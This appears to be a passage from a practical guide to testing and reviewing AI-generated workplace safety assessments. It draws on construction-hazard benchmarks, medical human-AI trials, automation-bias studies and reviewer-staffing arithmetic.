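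A firm assessing a new machine has no published answer to steer ChatGPT towards, so ChatGPT's first attempts are more informative than its later ones. It chose the right level for the weaving machine. For the gate, it got one of two levels right and set the other a step too high, erring on the side of caution.

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has tried having engineers review an AI tool's work in stages. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes the tool, which first expands a short account of a system into a fuller description and a set of requirements. After an engineer reviews these, the tool proposes hazards using a library of safety knowledge. In a small manufacturing case, this gave better results than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but the list was less complete than one from experts alone.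 The abstract gives no figures, so the size of these differences is unclear. Early review still makes sense, because an engineer can correct a wrong description before the tool bases a list of hazards on it.

### Site photographs

*How Reliable Are Large Language Models?*, a 2025 conference paper by Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, reports a test of five models: ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude. The models looked at 16 photographs of construction work in which 17 experts had identified 120 hazards. On average, the models found 29% to 33% of these hazards in each photograph. Between 58% and 75% of the hazards they named were not on the experts' list, although some may have been real hazards the experts left out.

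The models did best on common hazards such as falls, excavations and moving objects, and worst on noise, weather, awkward postures, radiation and pressure. Noise and radiation don't show up in a photograph, so the experts must have relied partly on what they knew about the work. Chaudhary and colleagues report that untrained participants in earlier studies performed about as well as the models, and that construction crews miss over 40% of hazards even where they use aids such as checklists.

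In *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models*, La Fata, Barone and Cammarata (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate the danger in 102 photographs rather than list the hazards. Half the photographs came from the web and half from building sites in Sicily. Four experts, each with 30 years' experience, rated the same scenes, and the researchers treated a score of at least 0.4 out of 1 as a reason to act. By that standard, 92 scenes were hazardous, and GPT-4o rated 28 of them too low. In one, workers without helmets stood within reach of a concrete pump's arm. The experts' average rating was 0.69, but GPT-4o gave the scene 0.3 and mentioned the high-visibility vests and the fencing.

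GPT-4o was 68.6% accurate across all 102 photographs. A system that flagged every photograph as hazardous would have been 90% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance when nearly every case is hazardous.

Most of GPT-4o's misses were close. In the published scores, 26 of the 28 scenes it rated too low had a score of 0.3. If the researchers had set its cut-off at 0.3, it would have missed only two hazardous scenes but flagged nine of the ten that the experts thought needed no action. A firm can often reduce misses by lowering the cut-off if it accepts more false alarms. It should then measure the result on new photographs, because a cut-off chosen to fit one set will perform better on that set than on others.

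GPT-4o missed 12 of 44 hazardous scenes from the Sicilian sites (27%) and 16 of 48 from the web (33%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. These counts, reported by La Fata and colleagues, don't support their suggestion that GPT-4o struggled more with photographs from real sites.

### SafeBuild-Bench

*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger test that uses photographs from real safety inspections. The researchers started with more than 100,000 inspection records from over 50 construction locations, collected between July and November 2025. Most of the records were repetitive, so the researchers used a small AI model to describe the hazards in each photograph, then favoured photographs for which its descriptions were least certain and avoided near-duplicates. Construction safety experts then checked the selected photographs and wrote the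 reference answers.

The finished benchmark has 3,314 tasks and covers 19 categories, including scaffolding, lifting, temporary electrics and scenes with no hazard. In 2,200 tasks, the model picks the main hazard from four options, and the wrong options are ones that people often confuse with the right one. In the other 1,114, it describes the hazard in its own words or states that there is none, and GPT-4o grades its answer against the experts'.

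The researchers tested 15 models, none of which had trained on the benchmark. These are the results for six of them.

| Model | Correct choice from four options | Correct on whether a hazard is present | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.7% | 72.6% | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 55.8% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.3% | 79.9% | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3% | 64.4% | 54.9 |
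| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 66.5% | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 38.2% | 30.1 |

Guessing would give 25% in the first column, so the weakest model did no better than chance. The overall score also includes the quality of the descriptions and an average across hazard categories. Because the researchers chose difficult photographs, a score of 60 does not mean a model would be wrong about 40% of the scenes in an ordinary week.

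The average across categories gives a rare type of hazard the same weight as a common one. Of the 15 models, 13 scored higher on this average than on plain accuracy. Kimi-K2.5, for example, scored 67.7% on the average and 48.7% on plain accuracy. The models therefore generally did better on the rarer categories in this test, although Cui and colleagues conclude from the average that rare hazards remain difficult. A rare category can still be easy to recognise. The models were fairly good at recognising lifting operations and temporary electrics, which involve distinctive objects, and worse at telling one type of scaffold from another.

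Every photograph is labelled with its month and site, so users can score models separately on each period or site. A model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions typically varied by 8 to 13 percentage points between its best and worst months. Since the models stayed the same, these differences come from the photographs, which change with the weather and the stage of construction.

Accuracy fell between some months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 46.4% in July to 54.6% in October, then fell 7.3 points to 47.3% in November. Kimi-K2.5 rose from 45.6% in July to 53.9% in September, then fell 4.1 points by November. Both ended above their July scores, so the results do not show a steady decline. October had only 66 questions, so chance alone could shift a score that month by about 12 points either way. But the variation remained when the researchers compared only categories that were stable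 across months.

SafeBuild-Bench provides less evidence about differences between sites. It does not report scores for individual sites or include a test in which developers adjust a system using some sites and then try it on others. Such a test would be a better guide to how a tool might perform on a firm's next project.

Stronger and weaker models made different kinds of mistakes. Kimi-K2.5 failed badly on 304 of the 1,114 descriptions. In 52% of these it described a plausible hazard that did not match the experts' answer, and in 31% it reported a hazard in a safe scene. Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, failed badly on 495, mostly by missing the hazard altogether. The stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch, since a reviewer who reads a convincing warning about one hazard may not look for another.

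Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one example, experts identified a gap in a safety net that could lead to a fall. The model described tangled cables and an unstable box but not the net, so its answer would not have alerted anyone on a real site to the gap. GPT-4o, the grader, still gave the answer 0.875 out of 1 because it had detected a hazard.

### Older models and imperfect answer keys

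None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and several papers published that year tested GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Newer models would probably do better, perhaps much better on photographs, but the improvement may be uneven, since GPT-5.5 was still poor at rating hazards in cars. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a current tool will fail. They are more useful for choosing what to test, such as combinations of hazards, controls that rely too much on procedures, and risk ratings.

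Experts' lists are also imperfect answer keys. When reviewers re-examined 60 SafeBuild-Bench questions that Gemini 3 Flash Preview had got wrong, they kept the original answer in 78% of cases. The researchers chose those questions because they were hard, so the rest of the key is probably more accurate. In SAFARI, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the labels before a senior colleague settled the differences. A model's answer is sometimes right when it differs from the key, and a hazard that both the experts and the model missed doesn't affect the score.

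A count of hazards also doesn't show which ones the AI missed. Suppose two tools each find 18 of the 20 hazards in a trench job. One misses sunburn and an untidy walkway, and the other misses trench collapse and carbon monoxide. Both score 90%, but only the second missed hazards that could kill the whole crew.

All of these studies compared AI output with reference answers or human work. None followed crews who used the advice to see whether fewer of them got hurt.

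### Testing a tool on past jobs

Published scores can help a firm decide which tools to try, but the firm still needs to test those tools on its own work. Past jobs are good test material because the firm knows what went wrong, what nearly went wrong and what the crew had to change on the day.

Before anyone runs the AI tool, a person who knows the job should use incident reports, permits and conversations with the crew to list the hazards and controls that the advice must contain. The tester then gives the tool only the information that the supervisor had before work began. If the tool can search company files, the tester should first remove the incident report and any later version of the risk assessment, since the tool may copy the answer from them. Each job is worth running several times because the drafts may differ.

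For each draft, the tester records any false statements and names every serious hazard that is missing. Cui and colleagues recommend keeping missed hazards separate from false alarms. The tester should also score the risk assessment that a person wrote for the original job. If that assessment missed the same hazards, the AI may be no worse than the firm's current practice.

Unusual jobs need a separate score, because a combined figure can hide a high miss rate on them. Suppose a firm tests 80 routine jobs and 20 unusual ones, and the AI misses a serious hazard in 2 of the routine jobs and 5 of the unusual ones. The overall miss rate is 7%, but it is 2.5% for routine work and 25% for unusual work. At a site where 40% of the jobs are unusual, the same two rates would give an overall miss rate of 11.5%.

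Some of the test jobs should involve hazards that seem acceptable one at a time. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) applies this idea to air quality, using a standard formula for combined exposure:

combined exposure = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each C is the measured concentration of a substance and each L is its limit. A total above 1 is a concern even if every substance is below its own limit. For example, two solvent vapours, each at 60% of its limit, give 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A tool that checks each reading separately would report no problem, much as the bulletin system missed the carbon monoxide.

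### The rule of three

A tool may miss nothing in a test, especially a small one. The rule of three estimates how high its miss rate could still be by dividing 3 by the number of cases. A tool with no misses in 60 cases could have a miss rate as high as about 3/60, or 5%.

The rule comes from the probability of a clean result. If a tool misses a serious hazard in a proportion p of jobs, its chance of getting through n jobs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool with a 5% miss rate would therefore pass a 60-job test about once in every 22 attempts, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit at the miss rate that would give a clean result 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

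| Jobs tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate by the rule | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The rule applies only when there are no misses. A single miss in 60 jobs raises the limit to about 8%. The rule also assumes that the test jobs are independent of each other and similar to the work ahead. Sixty ladder jobs with nearly identical descriptions provide little more information than one.

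If only 6 of the 60 jobs were unusual, the miss rate on unusual work could still be as high as 39% even with no misses on those 6. To lower that limit to 5%, the firm would need about 60 unusual jobs with no misses, which a small contractor might take years to collect. Several contractors could reach that number sooner by pooling their past jobs, as long as they do similar work.

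## Deciding how much review each output needs

A firm has to decide how many people should check each AI draft. Most firms have too few reviewers for three people to check every draft, and if one person skimmed each draft, the deadly jobs would get no more attention than the trivial ones. Miss rates from past jobs show where the tool is weak, but a supervisor also needs a quick way to sort the drafts that arrive each day.

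### Four questions

Someone who knows the job should answer four questions about it, ideally before reading the draft, because a tidy draft can make the job seem more routine than it is.

The question "How bad is the worst outcome?" deliberately leaves out likelihood, because the draft's estimate of likelihood may be wrong and multiplying likelihood by severity can make a deadly job look ordinary. The unlikely trench collapse, for example, scored 10, not far above the twisted ankle's 8.

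How unusual a job is depends on what the crew normally does and on which past jobs the firm used to test the tool. If the test included almost nothing similar, the job counts as unusual even if the crew finds it ordinary.

How much review an output needs depends partly on whether someone would notice a mistake before it hurt anyone. If a draft gives the wrong bolt size, the bolt won't fit and the fitter will ask about it. But if a draft leaves out the risk of carbon monoxide, workers could breathe it in without noticing, because they can't see or smell it.

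How much review an output needs depends partly on whether someone can check it against a source or the site. A reviewer can look up an exposure limit or measure the depth of a trench. But only an engineer's inspection can confirm an AI's opinion that a fire-damaged floor is strong enough, and the engineer's opinion should then replace the AI's.

A job that could cause only minor injuries starts with one reviewer, and a job that could kill or seriously injure someone starts with two. The firm adds one more reviewer if the job is unusual, if a mistake would stay hidden, or both. If the job could kill or seriously injure someone and nobody can check the advice before work starts, the firm should not use AI for it.

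| Decision | Worst outcome | Unusual job or hidden mistakes | Advice can be checked | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI | Death or serious injury | Yes or no | No | Deciding whether a fire-damaged floor will hold a crew |
| One reviewer | Minor injury | No | Yes | A checklist for tidying the site office |
| Two reviewers | Minor injury | Yes | Yes | Using an unfamiliar cleaning product that may irritate the skin |
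| Two reviewers | Death or serious injury | No | Yes | Putting up a standard scaffold, which an inspector compares with the design before anyone uses it |
| Three reviewers | Death or serious injury | Yes | Yes | Laying pipe in a trench beside a diesel heater, where a gas meter can test the air |

If nobody can check a piece of advice about a minor hazard, the reviewer should remove the advice or find the answer another way. If a long method statement covers both trivial and deadly work, the firm can split it or give the whole document as many reviewers as its most dangerous part needs.

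These cut-offs are judgment calls. A firm should move them if serious mistakes keep getting past a single reviewer, or if third reviewers rarely find anything. An extra reviewer adds less when reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### Changes that cancel an approval

Advice can go out of date when the site changes, so an approval should last only as long as the conditions it was based on.

| What changes | Example | Why the approval may no longer hold |
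|---|---|---|
| Weather or ground | Rain soaks the side of an excavation | The soil may need stronger support |
| Crew | The only person trained in rescue goes home ill | The rescue plan depends on that person |
| Equipment | The hire company delivers a larger excavator | Its arm may reach the overhead power line |
| Method | The crew cuts a pipe with a grinder instead of a hand cutter | Sparks could start a fire |
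| Materials | The supplier sends a solvent-based glue instead of a water-based one | The vapour may be toxic or flammable |
| Adjacent work | Another contractor starts welding on the floor above | Sparks and tools could fall on the crew |
| Location | A supervisor copies the assessment to another site | The buried cables and escape routes are different |

The crew will usually notice a change on site before the reviewer does, so the approval should list, in words the crew can use, the conditions it depends on. "Valid for this excavator, with nobody working overhead" is more useful than "valid unless conditions change". On sites that change daily, it also makes sense for approvals to expire at the end of the shift, in case nobody noticed a change.

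A change doesn't need a full review if one reviewer decides that it doesn't affect a hazard or a control and records why. If it does affect one, someone should answer the four questions again, because the change may have turned a routine job into an unusual one that needs another reviewer.

### When review reduces errors

Reviewers fix mistakes, but they also sometimes change correct advice into wrong advice. The error rate after review depends on both:

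error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct advice that the reviewer wrongly changes. The first term represents the AI's mistakes that the reviewer doesn't correct, and the second represents the mistakes that the reviewer introduces.

If the error rate e is 5%, then out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 are wrong and 950 are right, counting each omission as a wrong piece. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors fixes 30 and leaves 20. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 4% of the correct advice, that adds 38 new errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.8%. If the reviewer wrongly changes only 1%, that adds 9.5 new errors on average, and the error rate falls to 2.95%.

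Review reduces the number of errors when the reviewer fixes more than they introduce, so when ec is greater than (1 − e)w. Rearranging gives the highest w at which review still breaks even:

w = ec / (1 − e)

For the reviewer above, this limit is (0.05 × 0.60) / 0.95, or about 3.2%. It becomes stricter as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct advice that the reviewer could wrongly change. With an error rate of 0.5%, the same reviewer could wrongly change only about 0.3% of the correct advice before doing more harm than good.

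The invented system from earlier, which gets 2% of routine jobs and 30% of unusual ones wrong, shows why sorting matters. If a reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly changes 4% of its correct advice on both kinds of work, review raises the error rate on routine jobs from 2% to 4.7% but lowers the rate on unusual jobs from 30% to 14.8%. Real reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the errors on unusual jobs, but errors are much more common there.

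Counting errors this way treats a missed hazard and an unnecessary precaution as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed hazard is 50 times as harmful, and that all 50 of the AI's original errors are missed hazards. Without review, the total harm is 50 × 50 = 2,500 units. If the careless reviewer's 38 changes only add unnecessary precautions, the total harm after review is (20 × 50) + 38 = 1,038 units, less than half as much, even though the number of errors rises from 50 to 58. If the changes instead remove controls that the crew needed, the total harm is 58 × 50 = 2,900 units, and the crew would have been safer without the review.

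Firms should make it easier to add a control than to remove one. For example, a reviewer could list a hazard on suspicion alone, but would need to cite a measurement, a regulation or a site visit to delete one. Too many precautions can still do harm, as too many alerts do.

### Can review make a strong system worse?

If an AI system is much better at a task than its reviewers, their changes may do more harm than good. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how large that gap can be. Microsoft's medical system, MAI-DxO, starts with little information about a simulated patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual tests of medical AI for using multiple-choice questions and fixed case summaries. Dominic King of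 Microsoft AI made the same point in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from a medical journal. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

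If the physicians had replaced all of the system's diagnoses on the complex cases with their own, accuracy would have fallen from 83% to 36%. Reviewers normally change much less. By the formula, a physician who corrected half of the system's errors could wrongly change up to about 10% of its correct diagnoses before review lowered accuracy. However, the study used simulated patients and compared the system with individual physicians working without specialist colleagues. It did not test physicians as reviewers.

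*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring systems can be compared.

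*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger update on generative AI that used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight with unusual results reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

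The comparison with the better of the two is demanding because the researchers know which did better once the results are in, whereas a supervisor has to choose before the job starts. The comparison is still a useful warning that adding a person to a good system does not automatically improve it.

Medical trials show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they gave their own first,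 and 75% if they used traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the two groups that worked with it could be due to chance.

Revising a draft may suit people better than choosing a diagnosis. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Healthcare professionals gave a score of 4 or higher to an estimated 85.4% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 64.6% of the texts that physicians wrote alone and 53.3% of the unrevised AI drafts. Revising a draft is also closer to reviewing a method statement than choosing a diagnosis is. However, the study took place in one hospital and measured readers' ratings, not patient outcomes.

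In most of these experiments, the person and the AI probably had much the same information. On a worksite, a reviewer who has walked round the trench may assess its current condition better than the AI can, even if the AI has far more knowledge of soil mechanics. A reviewer who reads the draft in an office is more likely to replace good advice with a guess.

This suggests dividing the work, so the AI could search the regulations and data sheets while the reviewer concentrates on the site. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

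A firm can settle the question for its own work by extending its test on past jobs. It should score the AI's drafts before and after review to get e, c and w, and split the results into routine and unusual work. If review makes routine drafts worse, the firm should first stop reviewers from changing advice without evidence. Dropping the reviewer would remove the person most likely to notice that a job is no longer routine.

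### A tested way to assign one or two readers

Breast screening offers rare evidence that AI can help decide how many people should check a case. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), although most show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that needed only one reader.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and AI also helped them find suspicious areas.

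The main measure was interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They roughly correspond to hazards left off a hazard list. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
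| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with two readers. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met that criterion. Because the range includes increases, the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The evidence for a rise in detected cancers was clearer, and the radiologists had fewer readings to do. The AI both assigned the readers and helped them find cancers, so we can't tell from the trial how much each function contributed to the benefit.

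This method suits mammogram screening better than it suits safety drafts. Every mammogram is the same kind of image, the question is always whether it shows cancer, and most of the evidence is in the picture. Screening programmes also have huge numbers of earlier mammograms with known outcomes, and follow-up shows which cancers the readers missed. Safety drafts cover everything from ladders to chemical tanks, much of the evidence is outside the document, and an omission may never be discovered if nobody gets hurt.

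An AI score for a safety draft would have to reflect hazards the AI had no information about, and models' confidence is already unreliable on unfamiliar work. A firm could use an AI score to add a reviewer to a draft, but it should not use the score to remove one until it has tested the scoring on its own jobs, as Swedish researchers did with mammograms.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

The number of reviewers per draft determines how much staff time the firm has to set aside:

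reviewer hours = drafts × reviewers per draft × hours per check

Suppose a contractor produces 60 drafts a week. The review times below are invented, so a firm should replace them with how long its own reviews take, including any site visits.

| Reviewers per draft | Drafts per week | Time for each check | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 20 minutes | 12 |
| Two | 18 | 40 minutes | 24 |
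| Three | 6 | 60 minutes | 18 |
| Total | 60 | | 54 |

If each reviewer can spare 12 hours a week, the contractor needs five reviewers, for a total of 60 hours. The six most dangerous drafts take more time to review than the 36 simplest ones. If the contractor instead gave all 60 drafts three one-hour checks without sorting them, it would need 180 hours and 15 reviewers. With only five reviewers, the checks would probably be rushed.

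The weekly total assumes that drafts arrive evenly, but changes in conditions often affect many jobs at once, so the contractor can have enough reviewers for the week and still have too few on a given morning. Suppose overnight rain cancels the approvals for six drafts that need two reviewers and four that need three. Checking them again in full would take (6 × 2 × 40 minutes) + (4 × 3 × 60 minutes) = 20 hours. If the five reviewers each have two hours before the shift starts, they can do only half of it.

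### When requests for review arrive together

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals that day. The cars' requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The account does not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

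The checks were meant for uncertain situations, and the power cut made thousands of situations uncertain at once. Fortune (2025) reported that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure, and quoted the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who was concerned about the scale of the disruption. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

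Waymo's remedy was to give the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that each car would need to send fewer requests. After heavy rain, a contractor could similarly send one engineer to inspect the ground at every trench and give the findings to all the reviewers. That would save hours of repeated work, but a mistake by the engineer would affect every trench, so someone should check the findings separately.

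The order of review also matters. In a commentary, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Freeing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem. On a building site, reviewers may likewise have to settle where a crane will swing before they can approve the scaffold beside it. When jobs don't depend on each other, reviewers should start with those where a delay creates danger.

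A job without a valid approval should wait, even when the queue is long. Waiting can sometimes be dangerous, though. A half-supported trench, for example, can collapse while the crew waits for approval. For such jobs, the original approval should include instructions for leaving the work safe if the crew has to stop.

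## How the first reviewer checks a draft

The first reviewer should know the job and write down its main hazards before opening the AI's draft. Writing the list first protects the reviewer's judgement from the draft's influence and gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. Mistakes at each step tend to leave signs that the reviewer or a manager can look for.

| Step | Common mistake | Sign that it has happened |
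|---|---|---|
| Read the job details | Relying on the draft's summary of the job | The reviewer can't say how many people will do the work or with what equipment |
| See the site or speak to the crew | Asking only the manager | The reviewer's notes contain nothing that wasn't already in the paperwork |
| Write a short hazard list | Opening the draft first | The list follows the draft's order and wording |
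| Compare the list with the draft | Treating agreement as proof | The reviewer settles every difference in the draft's favour |
| Trace each rule, limit and number | Checking that a source exists without reading it | The record names a regulation but no country, section or date |
| Look for missing hazards | Rereading the draft from top to bottom | Every addition concerns a hazard the draft already mentions |
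| Look for stronger controls | Moving on once each hazard has some control | Nobody can explain why a stronger control was impracticable |
| Accept, amend or reject, and record why | Signing without giving a reason | The same record would fit any other draft |

### Before opening the draft

Suppose two fitters are going to replace a hot-water pump in a plant room. The reviewer starts with the work order, which should list the pump's location, the time of the job, the equipment the fitters will use and who else will be nearby. The reviewer should also read what the supervisor typed into the AI system, because models often respond to routine requests without correcting a false premise. If the supervisor wrote that the pipes were empty, the draft will probably be based on that, so the reviewer needs to find out who checked.

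A reviewer who visits the plant room can spot problems that nobody thought to write down, such as a leaking valve or a blocked exit. If the reviewer can't go, one of the fitters could walk round the room on a video call. The fitters also know how the work is really done, and asking them "What went wrong last time?" will probably get a more useful answer than "Is everything safe?"

The hazard list can be short, perhaps ten lines, and should start with whatever could kill or permanently injure someone. The reviewer saves it with a timestamp before opening the draft. A firm can enforce this by having its software hide the draft until the reviewer has saved a list.

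### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two effects of automation bias in fields such as aviation. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. A reviewer affected in both ways will miss omissions as well as false statements.

Training people to use AI critically does not eliminate the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations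 for three of the cases.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 | |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician. If all of the 14-point loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the physicians who received that advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Separating the two would have required a third group without AI. Every participant had the training, so the trial also does not show whether the training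 helped.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

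The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. A safety reviewer who knows the crew has more reason to be careful than an online worker, but wrong advice still misled many of the physicians and radiologists, who were also experts working on familiar kinds of task.

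### Is the machine to blame?

The trial with 44 physicians shows how bad advice affects them. It may not show that they trust machines too much, because wrong information could mislead people whatever its source.

Some evidence supports this view. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it was labeled as AI advice.

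People may also make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* looked at consultations in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Physicians who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the system hid its suggestion, they did so in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, a count of matching mistakes would greatly overstate how many came from following the AI.

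For a safety reviewer, the objection changes the explanation of the problem more than the remedy. A colleague's draft or last year's form can mislead in the same way, so those deserve the same check. Giving reviewers information that did not come from the draft may help more than telling them to distrust AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Writing the hazard list first is one way to provide that information. Experiments on this order have produced mixed results, mostly in medicine.

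In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Everyone could then reconsider, and final accuracy was about the same in either order.

The order did seem to affect how much people deferred to the AI. The researchers counted participants who were right only when the AI was right. Showing the AI's answer first raised their share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, although this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations from a language model.

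Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the physicians' task was so hard that, without AI, only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct. Wrong advice could not have lowered that figure much, so the finding is weak evidence that experts resist such advice.

In the trial with 70 clinicians described earlier, overall scores were similar whether or not clinicians saw the AI's opinion first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) also reports that those who saw it first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was better than most clinicians at these cases, so its influence often helped.

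These results are weak evidence that writing the list first improves accuracy in general. The case is stronger for hazard lists because every correct addition is useful, whereas a diagnosis usually has one right answer. In the earlier comparison, only 11 of 30 hazard types appeared in both the students' and ChatGPT's lists, and a student who had read ChatGPT's list first might not have looked for more. The saved list also shows what the reviewer knew before reading the draft.

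The reviewer should not give the AI their list until the AI has written its own. Everett and colleagues checked 58 of their cases for how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the AI had already received the clinician's answers. An AI draft that repeats the reviewer's list in better prose may look like confirmation while adding almost nothing.

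### Comparing the list with the draft

The reviewer now marks each hazard as on both lists, only on the reviewer's list, or only in the draft. A hazard that is only on the reviewer's list should normally go into the draft. The reviewer may have overlooked a hazard that is only in the draft, so they should ask the crew about it or look at the site again before anyone deletes it.

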